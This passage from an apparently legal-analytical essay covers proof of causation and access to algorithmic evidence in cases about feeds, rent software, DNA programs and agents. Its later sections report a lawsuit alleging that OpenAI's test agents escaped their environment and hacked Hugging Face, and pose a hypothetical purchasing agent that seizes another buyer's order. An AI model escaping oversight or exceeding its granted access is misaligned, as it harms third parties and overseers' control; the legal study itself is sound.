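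Neither Dutch ruling establishes how a feed affects people. The Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly gives users information and choices, and someone seeking compensation for an illness must still prove its cause under national law.

### Separating the feed from the posts

The failed claim over the Charleston murders shows how much detail a complaint needs about causation. The Fourth Circuit held that the daughter would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly alleged proximate cause. She said that Roof had seen extremist posts on Facebook, joined extremist groups there and put white supremacist symbols in his profile picture. She did not say how much time he spent on the site or how it had radicalised him, and by her own account his radicalisation began with a Google search. The alleged causal link is much more direct in Nylah Anderson's case, since she allegedly copied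 what she had just seen in a video.

K.G.M.'s theory required distinguishing the posts from the way the app delivered them. Suppose researchers could randomly assign similar teenagers to a feed that stops after 50 posts or one that never ends, and to ordinary posts or posts about ideal bodies. These invented figures show how many in each group might develop an anxiety disorder within a year.

| | Ordinary posts | Posts about ideal bodies |
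|---|---|---|
| **Feed that stops** | 10% | 12% |
| **Endless feed** | 14% | 24% |

The endless feed adds 4 percentage points when the posts are ordinary, which is clearly an effect of design. Posts about bodies add 2 points when the feed stops, which is clearly an effect of content. Together they add 14 points, so 8 appear only when the two are combined. Under Kuhl's approach, a jury could count these 8 because the endless feed impelled the teenagers to keep looking. The Fourth Circuit would probably refuse to count them, since a claimant could prove them only by showing that the posts were harmful. Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to content is mostly about this combined effect.

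Even perfect figures for groups would not settle an individual case. Of every 24 teenagers who became ill while using the endless feed and seeing the posts about bodies, 12 would have become ill with a feed that stopped. On that evidence alone, the chance that the endless feed made the difference for any one of them is exactly 50%, and a claimant who had to satisfy the ordinary "but for" test would lose. California's instruction on substantial factors has an optional sentence with a similar effect, that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The calculation would be too strict if the endless feed also made the 12 who would have become ill anyway more severely ill.

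Nobody may expose children to something to see whether it makes them ill, but platforms routinely test design changes on randomly chosen users. Records of these tests may show whether turning off autoplay reduced late-night use or complaints about sleep. A staggered launch can be almost as informative if a feature reached one country months before it reached a similar country. Comparing people who choose a chronological feed with those who do not is much less reliable, because the first group may already be more careful about their use.

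Switching to a chronological feed changes which posts users see as well as their order, so it does not isolate the effect of the feed's design. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting adult users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, but saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. To test infinite scroll, an expert would have to keep the same posts in the same order and change only whether the feed ends.

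An individual claimant would naturally turn next to the platform's logs, which could show how often she kept watching videos that autoplay had started and how many of the posts she saw came from accounts she followed or had searched for. An expert could compare the dates in the logs with her medical records and school attendance. If her symptoms began two years before she opened an account and did not get worse afterwards, the logs would be of little help to her. If her symptoms worsened soon after the app introduced a feature and eased in months when she had no phone, the feature would be a much more likely cause, although a change at home in the same months could produce the same pattern.

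## Access to the code and the reliability of machine evidence

A platform's logs help a claimant only if the platform kept them and a court lets her see them. Most companies strongly resist disclosing such material. In a California case, the rent software vendor Yardi instead handed over its source code at the start of discovery and won because of what the code showed.

### The rent program that Yardi opened

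In February 2024 Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney sued Yardi and several landlords in a state court in Alameda County. They alleged a "give to get" deal, in which each landlord entered its confidential rents into Yardi's program knowing the program would use them to calculate its competitors' rents. Judge Michael Markman let the case proceed on much the same grounds as the federal judge in *Duffy v. Yardi*.

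The two sides agreed to limit the first phase of discovery to whether, and how, Yardi's programs used one customer's pricing data to produce recommendations for another. Yardi gave the renters the source code for the program, which it now calls Revenue IQ, and experts reported on it. Yardi and two of the landlords then asked for summary judgment.

The code showed that the program does not use one landlord's entries to recommend another landlord's rents. It can take account of comparable buildings, usually three to five that the landlord picks for each type of flat. Yardi's agents collect rent figures for its databases by phoning landlords and posing as people looking for a home. A landlord can also switch on a rule that applies nationwide weights to the landlord's own figures to predict how many of its flats will be available in 30 days.

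In *Mach v. Yardi*, Judge Markman granted Yardi summary judgment on 6 October 2025. He accepted that a rent can be commercially sensitive even if anyone can learn it by calling. But he found that a landlord whom Yardi had tricked over the phone had not agreed to share anything with its competitors, and this seemed to him "the exact opposite" of the alleged deal.

The renters had meanwhile changed their argument. They now said that the program's data did not matter, because Yardi had invited the landlords to adopt a common pricing program to beat the market, and the landlords had accepted. Each landlord had a licence from Yardi, but Markman found nothing that connected the landlords with one another. Following *Gibson*, he held that competitors may take advice from the same source. He also thought that the new theory would fall under the rule of reason, so the renters would have to prove market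 power across California's whole rental market, but he did not base his decision on this.

He was more convincing about the data than about the new theory. Discovery had covered only the software, so the renters had had little chance to look for e-mails between landlords and Yardi's consultants. They were partly to blame, because they had agreed to start with the software and their own complaint was mainly about data. Still, a company that helps to choose which issue is examined first will favour one on which its code supports its case.

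It is unclear whose records produced the nationwide weights. If Yardi used its customers' records, each landlord's data had a tiny effect on the others' vacancy forecasts. That would resemble the training on old, widely pooled data that the Justice Department accepted in its RealPage decree.

*Mach* was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025). Markman ruled, without weighing the evidence, that the renters had none from which a jury could find an agreement. This is still a much firmer result than a ruling on a complaint. He called Yardi's production of its code "forthright" and "critical to answering key questions". Yardi (2025) said it had asked the court for the chance to show how its software worked.

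Yardi's lawyers described the ruling as the first to end such claims by looking at the source code (Koenig, 2025, *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit*). Within weeks, Yardi was making the same argument in *Duffy* (Dixon, 2025, *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*).

### How companies keep a system closed

A company may refuse to disclose its code even when the code would clear it, because a competitor could profit from a leak, so judges cannot treat every refusal as an admission of fault. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews about a dozen disputes over automated systems and sorts the companies' objections into two groups. In the first group, companies challenge the request by claiming that a general description of the method or the vendor's own studies are enough, or that a person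 made the final decision and the program had little influence. In the second, they object to the harm of disclosure, such as lost trade secrets, invaded privacy or high cost.

Together, the two kinds of objection require the claimant to explain why she needs the material, which she can't do well until she has seen it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" and give Workday's case as one example. The judge accepted Workday's statement that it had no data evaluating its tools for bias. Workday withheld internal audits as legally privileged. It also withheld records of who had applied for which jobs because they belonged to its customers, although they were stored on its own servers. It did agree to produce training data for one of its models.

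Splitting discovery into phases worked quickly in *Mach* but has gone badly for the Black homeowners who sued State Farm. State Farm's witnesses confirmed nearly two dozen tools that route insurance claims or help to spot possible fraud. Its lawyers objected to questions about how the tools worked because the first phase covered only which tools existed. State Farm then tried to move straight to the dispute over a class action, but the court refused and ordered the second phase in June 2025. A first phase is useful if it establishes the fact on which the case depends, which a list of tools does not do.

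Lawsuits over a Michigan program called MiDAS show how hard it can be to obtain even basic records. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used it to accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of its decisions and found no actual fraud in 93 percent. When some of the accused sued, the state agency proposed to produce their records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. Lawyers for one of the program's makers said that a single database query would be enough. Several contractors' mailboxes had also disappeared, some after the agency had a duty to preserve them.

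Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges:

1. The judge asks whether the claimant could already prove her case without more access, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. She gets more only if the answers are no and yes.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company, and does the same for the least access that would reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
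3. The company may offer a substitute that is equally useful and no worse on that ratio. It may also keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt it.

The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise have to spend to get the same access, and the risk is the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the hospital's rejected applicant could learn what she needs by running test applications through the vendor's program. Building an equivalent program would cost her $500,000, and the vendor's expected loss is $50,000, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 10. She also requests the training data, which would cost $2 million to replicate. The data are worth $4 million to the vendor and have a 10 percent chance of leaking, so the expected loss is $400,000, the ratio is 5, and the request for the data fails.

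That outcome may be right if the test applications are enough. But the second step disadvantages any claimant whose minimum access carries almost no risk, because almost any further access will have a lower ratio. Few judges could put reliable figures on the two sides of the ratio anyway. The third step is better, because a claimant who can query the program can often do without the code, and a judge can bargain over substitutes without calculating a ratio.

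### Scores that nobody could check

When a vendor will not give access to its system, a court can instead stop the operator from relying on it. Houston's school district licensed EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used the scores to dismiss teachers and award bonuses. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

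SAS kept its code secret even from the district. Under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it, the teachers' expert got far more information than any teacher had received but still could not reproduce the scores. Each score depended on every other teacher's data, so correcting one score meant rerunning the whole analysis. The judge called this a "house-of-cards fragility".

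The district replied that principals made the final decisions. The judge found this unpersuasive because the school board aimed to remove 85 percent of teachers with ineffective ratings and evaluated principals on whether they met such targets. Having a person make the final decision is weak evidence of independent judgement if the employer penalises that person for exercising it.

The judge left SAS's trade secrets intact, reasoning that when a public body bases important decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. He let the teachers' procedural due process claim proceed but rejected their other constitutional claims. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of EVAAS scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

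In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Eric Loomis had received due process at sentencing, even though the vendor of a risk assessment program called COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed his answers. Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending on all three of its scales, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned the scores among other factors. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information about himself, dispute the resulting scores and read the vendor's published guide.

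The court required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to carry a written warning, rather than ordering disclosure. The warning must state that the vendor keeps the weights secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The court had relied partly on a study from New York. The warning gives a sentencing judge a reason to be cautious but no indication of how wrong a particular score might be. The court could defend the difference from Houston on the ground that Loomis's scores were one factor among several, but its ruling still left him to bear the consequences of the vendor's secrecy.

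In Australia, experts for both sides were able to study the hotel comparison site Trivago. Its advertisements suggested it would find the cheapest rate for a room, but the consumer regulator alleged that its ranking favoured booking sites that paid Trivago more for each click. In 2020 the Federal Court found that the payment was a very significant factor in the ranking. Trivago's data showed that its most prominent offer was more expensive than an available alternative in 66.8 percent of listings. Trivago lost its appeal, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million.

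The regulator had an easier task than Loomis or the teachers, because it had to prove what the algorithm did across many searches and compare that with the advertisements. It did not have to explain any single ranking or show that anyone had meant to mislead. The expert analysis of the ranking and the 66.8 percent figure supported each other. The large weight on payments helped explain why more expensive offers came first, and the figure showed how often that happened.

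### One DNA program, two answers

Sometimes a machine's output is itself the evidence, as when a program reports that a suspect's DNA is on a gun. The judge must then decide whether a jury may hear it. Under the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 case, the method must have general acceptance in its field. Federal judges use the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. They usually ask:

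- whether anyone can test the method
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it is wrong
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant field accepts it

The party offering the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable, but does not have to show that the result is correct.

Two courts have recently applied these tests to TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or complex for ordinary methods. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability if a random person did instead.

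Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, linked him to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. His lawyers asked for the program's 170,000 lines of source code. The vendor, Cybergenetics, offered to let their expert inspect it under supervision and take notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million liability for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person would need about eight and a half years to read the whole program.

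In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the prosecution to provide the code and the development records under a reasonable protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need. The judge considers whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the vendor's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett's own expert could run the code, whereas the claimant in the Austrian Dun & Bradstreet case could at most hope that a judge would read the formula for her.

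The prosecution had pointed to 36 validation studies. Perlin had co-written six of the seven that appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and none of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The history of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, also influenced the judges. An independent reading of its code revealed an undocumented step that earlier validation studies had missed. The step dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation, which overstated the likelihood of guilt.

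The judges also noted that nobody can check a likelihood ratio directly. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio depends on modelling assumptions, and there is no true value to compare it with.

They cited errors in another program, STRmix, as a second warning, but this example is weaker because, as they acknowledged, testing had found those errors before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) also argued in a response that some of the briefs in Pickett's case had misdescribed its product. Defendants who get access to the code may still fail to keep the evidence out. In March 2025 a New Jersey trial judge refused to exclude STRmix results in the case of Paul Caneiro, in an order of about 200 pages published by New Jersey Courts.

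Five years after Pickett's appeal, a federal court reached the opposite conclusion about TrueAllele. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA on the gun was his, but TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal over the DNA evidence. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the evidence was admissible and that the defence did not need the source code.

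Bove's main reason was that the defence could test the program without the source code. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, a log of changes to the code and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program includes someone whose DNA is not in the mixture. In a 2014 study of DNA from real cases, Perlin and Virginia's forensic department found a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent. Cybergenetics had also run the DNA from the gun through five unrelated programs and got similar ratios.

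That last comparison is better evidence than general studies because it concerns the same sample. It is not conclusive, since the vendor ran it and all the programs may share an assumption, such as how many people touched the gun. In tests on known mixtures, the laboratory knows who contributed, which also answers much of the objection that a likelihood ratio has no true value. These tests are less likely to catch a fault that appears only with unusual data.

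The rulings differ partly because the courts were answering different questions. The New Jersey judges applied broad state rules on discovery before a final decision on reliability, whereas Bove wrote that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device". They also disagreed about whose acceptance of a method counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists, but Bove included only people who work in forensic DNA identification. His choice is hard to defend when the dispute is about a programming error, because a geneticist may be unable to find one.

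Most courts have sided with Bove. Cen and colleagues found that judges refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants sought TrueAllele's code. Bove noted that experts in an earlier case had seen the code under a protective order, and that one of them testified for Anderson without naming a specific fault. This is some reassurance about TrueAllele, but it also suggests that protective orders can guard a vendor's secrets well enough that courts need not refuse access when someone's freedom is at stake.

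### Machine output without an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which incorporates the *Daubert* standard, governs expert testimony. A party might try to avoid it by offering a program's analysis without an expert witness. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A judge could admit the output only if it rested on enough data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

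The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The Justice Department opposed it as unnecessary. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force. It could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must adopt it and Congress must have time to object. One objection is that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts, leaving nobody in court who can answer questions about the method. A judge could respond by excluding the output, since the party offering it has the burden.

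Rule 707 would affect these cases less than its subject suggests. It would apply if a landlord asked a model to estimate what rents would have been without Yardi and offered the answer as proof. It would generally not apply when the program's own behaviour is in dispute. An applicant who shows the court her low score is proving that the program gave it to her, not that it was accurate. Her expert's tests of the program would still have to satisfy Rule 702.

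### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984 the law required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. The requirement had become a formality for routine records, and a certificate that a machine seemed to be working revealed little about hidden faults.

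The Post Office scandal showed the danger of the presumption that computers work correctly. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, reported that money was missing from branches across the country. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches, mostly of theft or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, whose lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, and she went to prison while pregnant.

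In theory, the presumption does not shift the burden of proof. Once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is right. In practice, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of a fault. Misra could say that the figures were wrong, but she could not identify the error responsible. Cen and colleagues describe the same problem in American discovery, though the claimant there usually risks losing a civil case rather than being convicted of a crime.

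In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil suit by about 550 branch managers, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The experts relied heavily on Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, whose importance the Post Office had at first played down. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

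Some presumption of reliability is sensible, because without one a prosecutor might need an expert to prove every till receipt and phone bill. It is much harder to justify when the evidence against someone comes from a complex system whose owner is also the prosecutor. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed that a party relying on such a system should first disclose its known errors, its security procedures and any audits. This would cost far less than a review of the code, and the error records would have helped Misra more.

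From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how criminal courts should treat evidence generated by software. Parliament had not replaced the presumption by the end of 2025.

### What source code reveals about a learned model

Markman could rely on source code because the renters' claim was about where the data went, and people had written the instructions that moved the data. Reading source code also works for part of a learned system. The code around a hiring model can show which fields the model receives, what score leads to a rejection and whether an employer added its own filter.

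An expert cannot tell from the code how a model treats the people it scores, because that depends on numbers set during training. For example, an expert who reads the line of code that applies one of Yardi's nationwide weights learns that the program uses the weight, but not whose records produced it or whether it is a good estimate. The problem is larger for a language model, which has billions of weights and may run on much the same code as a model that behaves quite differently. As Cen and colleagues note, even nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems, so a harmless description of the method may fit a harmful model.

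| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does a rival's private rent enter today's recommendation? | Source code, and a test that changes only that rent |
| Did rivals' rents help to train the model? | Training data and records of each training run |
| Did a career break lower this applicant's score? | The version that scored her, run with and without the break |
| Does the program reject women more often? | Logs of applicants and their results |
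| Did anyone know? | Test reports, complaints and e-mails |

Some models also give different answers to the same question, so one comparison can mislead. Suppose a language model passes an applicant's CV 22 percent of the time when it shows a career break and 31 percent when it does not. If an expert runs each version once, the results will match about 61 percent of the time, and the break will seem to make no difference. If she runs each version 1,000 times, the expected gap of nine percentage points is more than four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. She needs enough access to run the program thousands of times, which a supervised visit to the vendor's office will not provide.

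Anyone examining the code also needs the right version. The version of TrueAllele used on the evidence against Pickett was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Other records may have been deleted. Canada's immigration officers used a program called Chinook to process visa applications, and their department deleted the program's spreadsheets every day. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) the court accepted that it did not need them.

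American companies must take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. If a company fails to do so, a federal judge may tell jurors to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, but only when the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine overwriting seldom meets that test. A rejected applicant who suspects a hospital's program should therefore write to the hospital and the vendor early, asking them to keep the model, its settings and her record, because a court order cannot recover a version that nobody saved.

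## Autonomous agents and the rules courts already have

A hiring program makes one choice about each application, and an expert with the saved version can rerun that choice. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It may take hundreds of steps, some inside other companies' systems, and the person who set the goal may never learn about most of them. Each step depends on the result of the one before. Courts have decided only a few cases that bear on such systems, and the first was a dispute over a few hundred dollars involving an ordinary chatbot.

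### Early cases about chatbots and a shopping agent

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers and was told that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

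Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. He took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website. Moffatt had to prove it was more likely than not that Air Canada had carelessly given him misleading information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He proved most of this with a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need to know why it had given a wrong answer. He inferred carelessness from the error and from the lack of any reason why customers should check one page of a website against another. That inference is a little quick, since careful companies also make mistakes,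 but Air Canada offered no evidence that it had tested the chatbot.

The airline also lost on points where it held the evidence and did not produce it. Its defence based on the contract terms failed because it did not supply them. It did not show what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call, about C$380 each way. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal made findings of fact after both sides had submitted evidence, but its decisions do not bind other courts.

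Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app's design was dangerous for children. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in the conversations, much as Judge Kuhl later separated Instagram's design from its posts. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed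 to settle, so the court will not decide whether the app contributed to the boy's death.

The closest case to one involving an autonomous agent is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can buy things for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and under a similar Californian law. In March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct while the case continues.

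In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith wrote that the anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and he considered Perplexity's Assistant a tool. He reasoned that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives pictures of the user's screen, but its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Because the law is mainly a criminal statute, the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

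*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of the trial judge's order as "a shockingly poor effort". That seems harsh, because a shopper who asks for a cheap kettle does not choose which pages the Assistant opens, and Amazon had a fair argument that Perplexity's servers do. Smith's ruling covers only the evidence then before the court. It leaves open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough for Amazon's argument to succeed, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other claims, such as negligence.

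The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon tried to change the record by filing an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. No court has yet ruled on that accusation.

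Rivers and Smith both treated the software as a tool, but they attributed its actions to parties in different positions. The airline was responsible for what its chatbot said because it had put the chatbot on its own website. The shopper had switched on the Assistant, so the shopper, not the company that built and ran it, entered Amazon's store. A court that treats software as a tool can't blame the software, but it still has to decide who was using it.

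### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No judge has ruled on the claims, so the statements below about what OpenAI knew are allegations.

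The state's case depends on what OpenAI could have expected, and it does not allege that anyone at the company wanted the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and left out safeguards that it builds into its public products. It allegedly overlooked obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out of their test environment. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state concluded the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

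The number of earlier incidents is limited evidence that this attack was foreseeable, because an agent that opened the wrong folder and an agent that attacked another company could both count as a loss of control. The state also needs to know how similar those incidents were, who at OpenAI heard about them and what those people changed afterwards. The state says that OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered its subpoenas (legal demands for documents) with little more than public information and redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) lists obstruction of the state's investigations among the main accusations.

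OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It added that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If all the labs have seen agents misbehave, OpenAI may be no more careless than its rivals, but it would have a harder time arguing that nobody could have expected an incident.

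A company that investigates its own failures produces evidence against itself, and courts could discourage careful investigation if they punish companies for it. American law already offers some protection. Under both the federal and the Californian rules of evidence, a claimant generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless. That rule probably covers OpenAI's new safeguards, but it may not cover the company's reports on what went wrong, since many courts distinguish between fixing a problem and investigating it.

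### California's bar on one defence

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. When a claimant alleges harm by artificial intelligence that the defendant developed, modified or used, the section bars the defendant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a chatbot, a hiring model and a purchasing agent.

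The law does not affect any other defence, and expressly lets a defendant bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A late amendment to the bill, on 2 September 2025, clarified this, according to a California Legislature analysis for the Senate. Another Legislature analysis explains that a claimant in a negligence case must still prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss.

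AB 316 mainly bars a defendant from arguing that the agent's own choice came between the defendant's conduct and the harm, as another person's free choice sometimes does. It does not make anyone liable or move the burden of proof. The defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the evidence for the two arguments is almost the same. If an expert testifies that the agent's behaviour "surprised everyone", a judge will have to decide whether that testimony is about autonomy or foreseeability.

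The law may not apply to the suit against OpenAI, because its text covers harm to the plaintiff. The plaintiff in that suit is the state, but much of the alleged harm fell on private organisations.

### A purchasing agent that changed someone else's order

A hypothetical case shows a gap in the existing rules. Ashby, a pump maker in California, buys a purchasing agent from a vendor. Ashby's purchasing manager gives the agent access to a supplier's ordering system and tells it to get valves cheaply. Valves are scarce that month. The agent changes an order that Birch, a tractor maker, has placed with the same supplier, and 4,000 valves go to Ashby instead. Birch's assembly line is idle for ten days, costing Birch $20,000 a day, and Birch sues Ashby for $200,000.

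Nobody at Ashby chose to alter Birch's order, but no established rule would hold the agent responsible instead. In contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every American state has adopted, lets programs make binding contracts that no person reviewed. Its official comments explain that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The comments also anticipate programs that learn and act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the rule. Ashby must therefore pay for the valves. Whether it must also pay Birch, with which it has no contract, is a separate question.

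On the tool view, the alteration is Ashby's act, just as a mistake in its old ordering program would be, and Birch must still prove that a person at Ashby or the vendor did something wrong. On the inference view, a court would look at who set the goal, who granted the access and who could have limited it, and might find that Ashby and the vendor share responsibility. On the explanation view, what matters is that Ashby let the agent act without supervision. Ashby could also be liable under the anti-hacking law, because by Smith's reasoning the user is the one who enters the other company's computers, and Ashby is the user here. Birch would have to show that Ashby entered them intentionally.

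Under the tool view, Birch may be worse off because Ashby used a program instead of a human buyer. If an Ashby employee had altered Birch's order to please his boss, Ashby would normally be liable as his employer, even if it had chosen and supervised him carefully. That rule may not cover software unless courts extend it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. (A vendor can be one, as in *Mobley*.) AB 316 does not remove the difference, because it only takes away a defence and Birch still has to prove a wrong.

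In California, a company that disrupts a contract between two others can be liable even if that was not its aim, as long as it knew disruption was substantially certain. The instruction to secure parts cheaply proves almost nothing about intent, because every buyer gets the same instruction. *Quoine* does not help Birch much either, because nobody wrote a rule about other customers' orders that a court could trace to its author.

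The period after the alteration is more promising. Suppose the agent sends the manager a summary that evening, including the fact that it moved valves from an existing order. If she reads it and keeps the valves, she knows whose parts they probably are and that somebody will go short. Supporters of all three views would count this against Ashby. If she never opens the summary, they would disagree. Supporters of the tool view would find no intent. Supporters of the inference view would ask whether the agent had done similar things before and whether Ashby knew and kept using it, as they would with the owner of a pricing program that has learned to punish price cuts. Bathaee would accept her reliance on a system she did not understand as some evidence of intent, and would not require intent at all if she barely supervised it.

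Birch could avoid the dispute by suing for negligence, but American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a long gas leak emptied the neighbourhood. Courts make an exception when the defendant's work was closely linked to the particular claimant. Birch could argue that the agent took valves only from its order, and Ashby would answer that it had never heard of Birch. If the exception does not apply, the careless company may owe nothing in negligence, however clear the evidence is, and Birch may be left with only a claim that requires knowledge. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive would not help Birch because it covers only harm to individuals.

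**What caused the loss.** Without the alteration, the valves would have gone to Birch, so the alteration seems to pass the "but for" test. But if the supplier's own machine broke down that week and Birch's valves would have arrived four days late anyway, the agent caused only six idle days and $120,000 of the loss. All three views accept that subtraction if somebody proves the breakdown. They disagree about whether the link between the alteration and the loss was direct enough. If a court asks whether Ashby could foresee that its agent would change a tractor maker's order, the answer is probably no. If it asks whether an agent with access to a supplier's system and a goal of cheap parts might obtain them at another customer's expense, the answer is probably yes. The tool view tends towards the narrow description, and Bathaee's scheme towards the broad one. An inference supporter would want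 to know how often agents of this kind do such things, which a test can measure.

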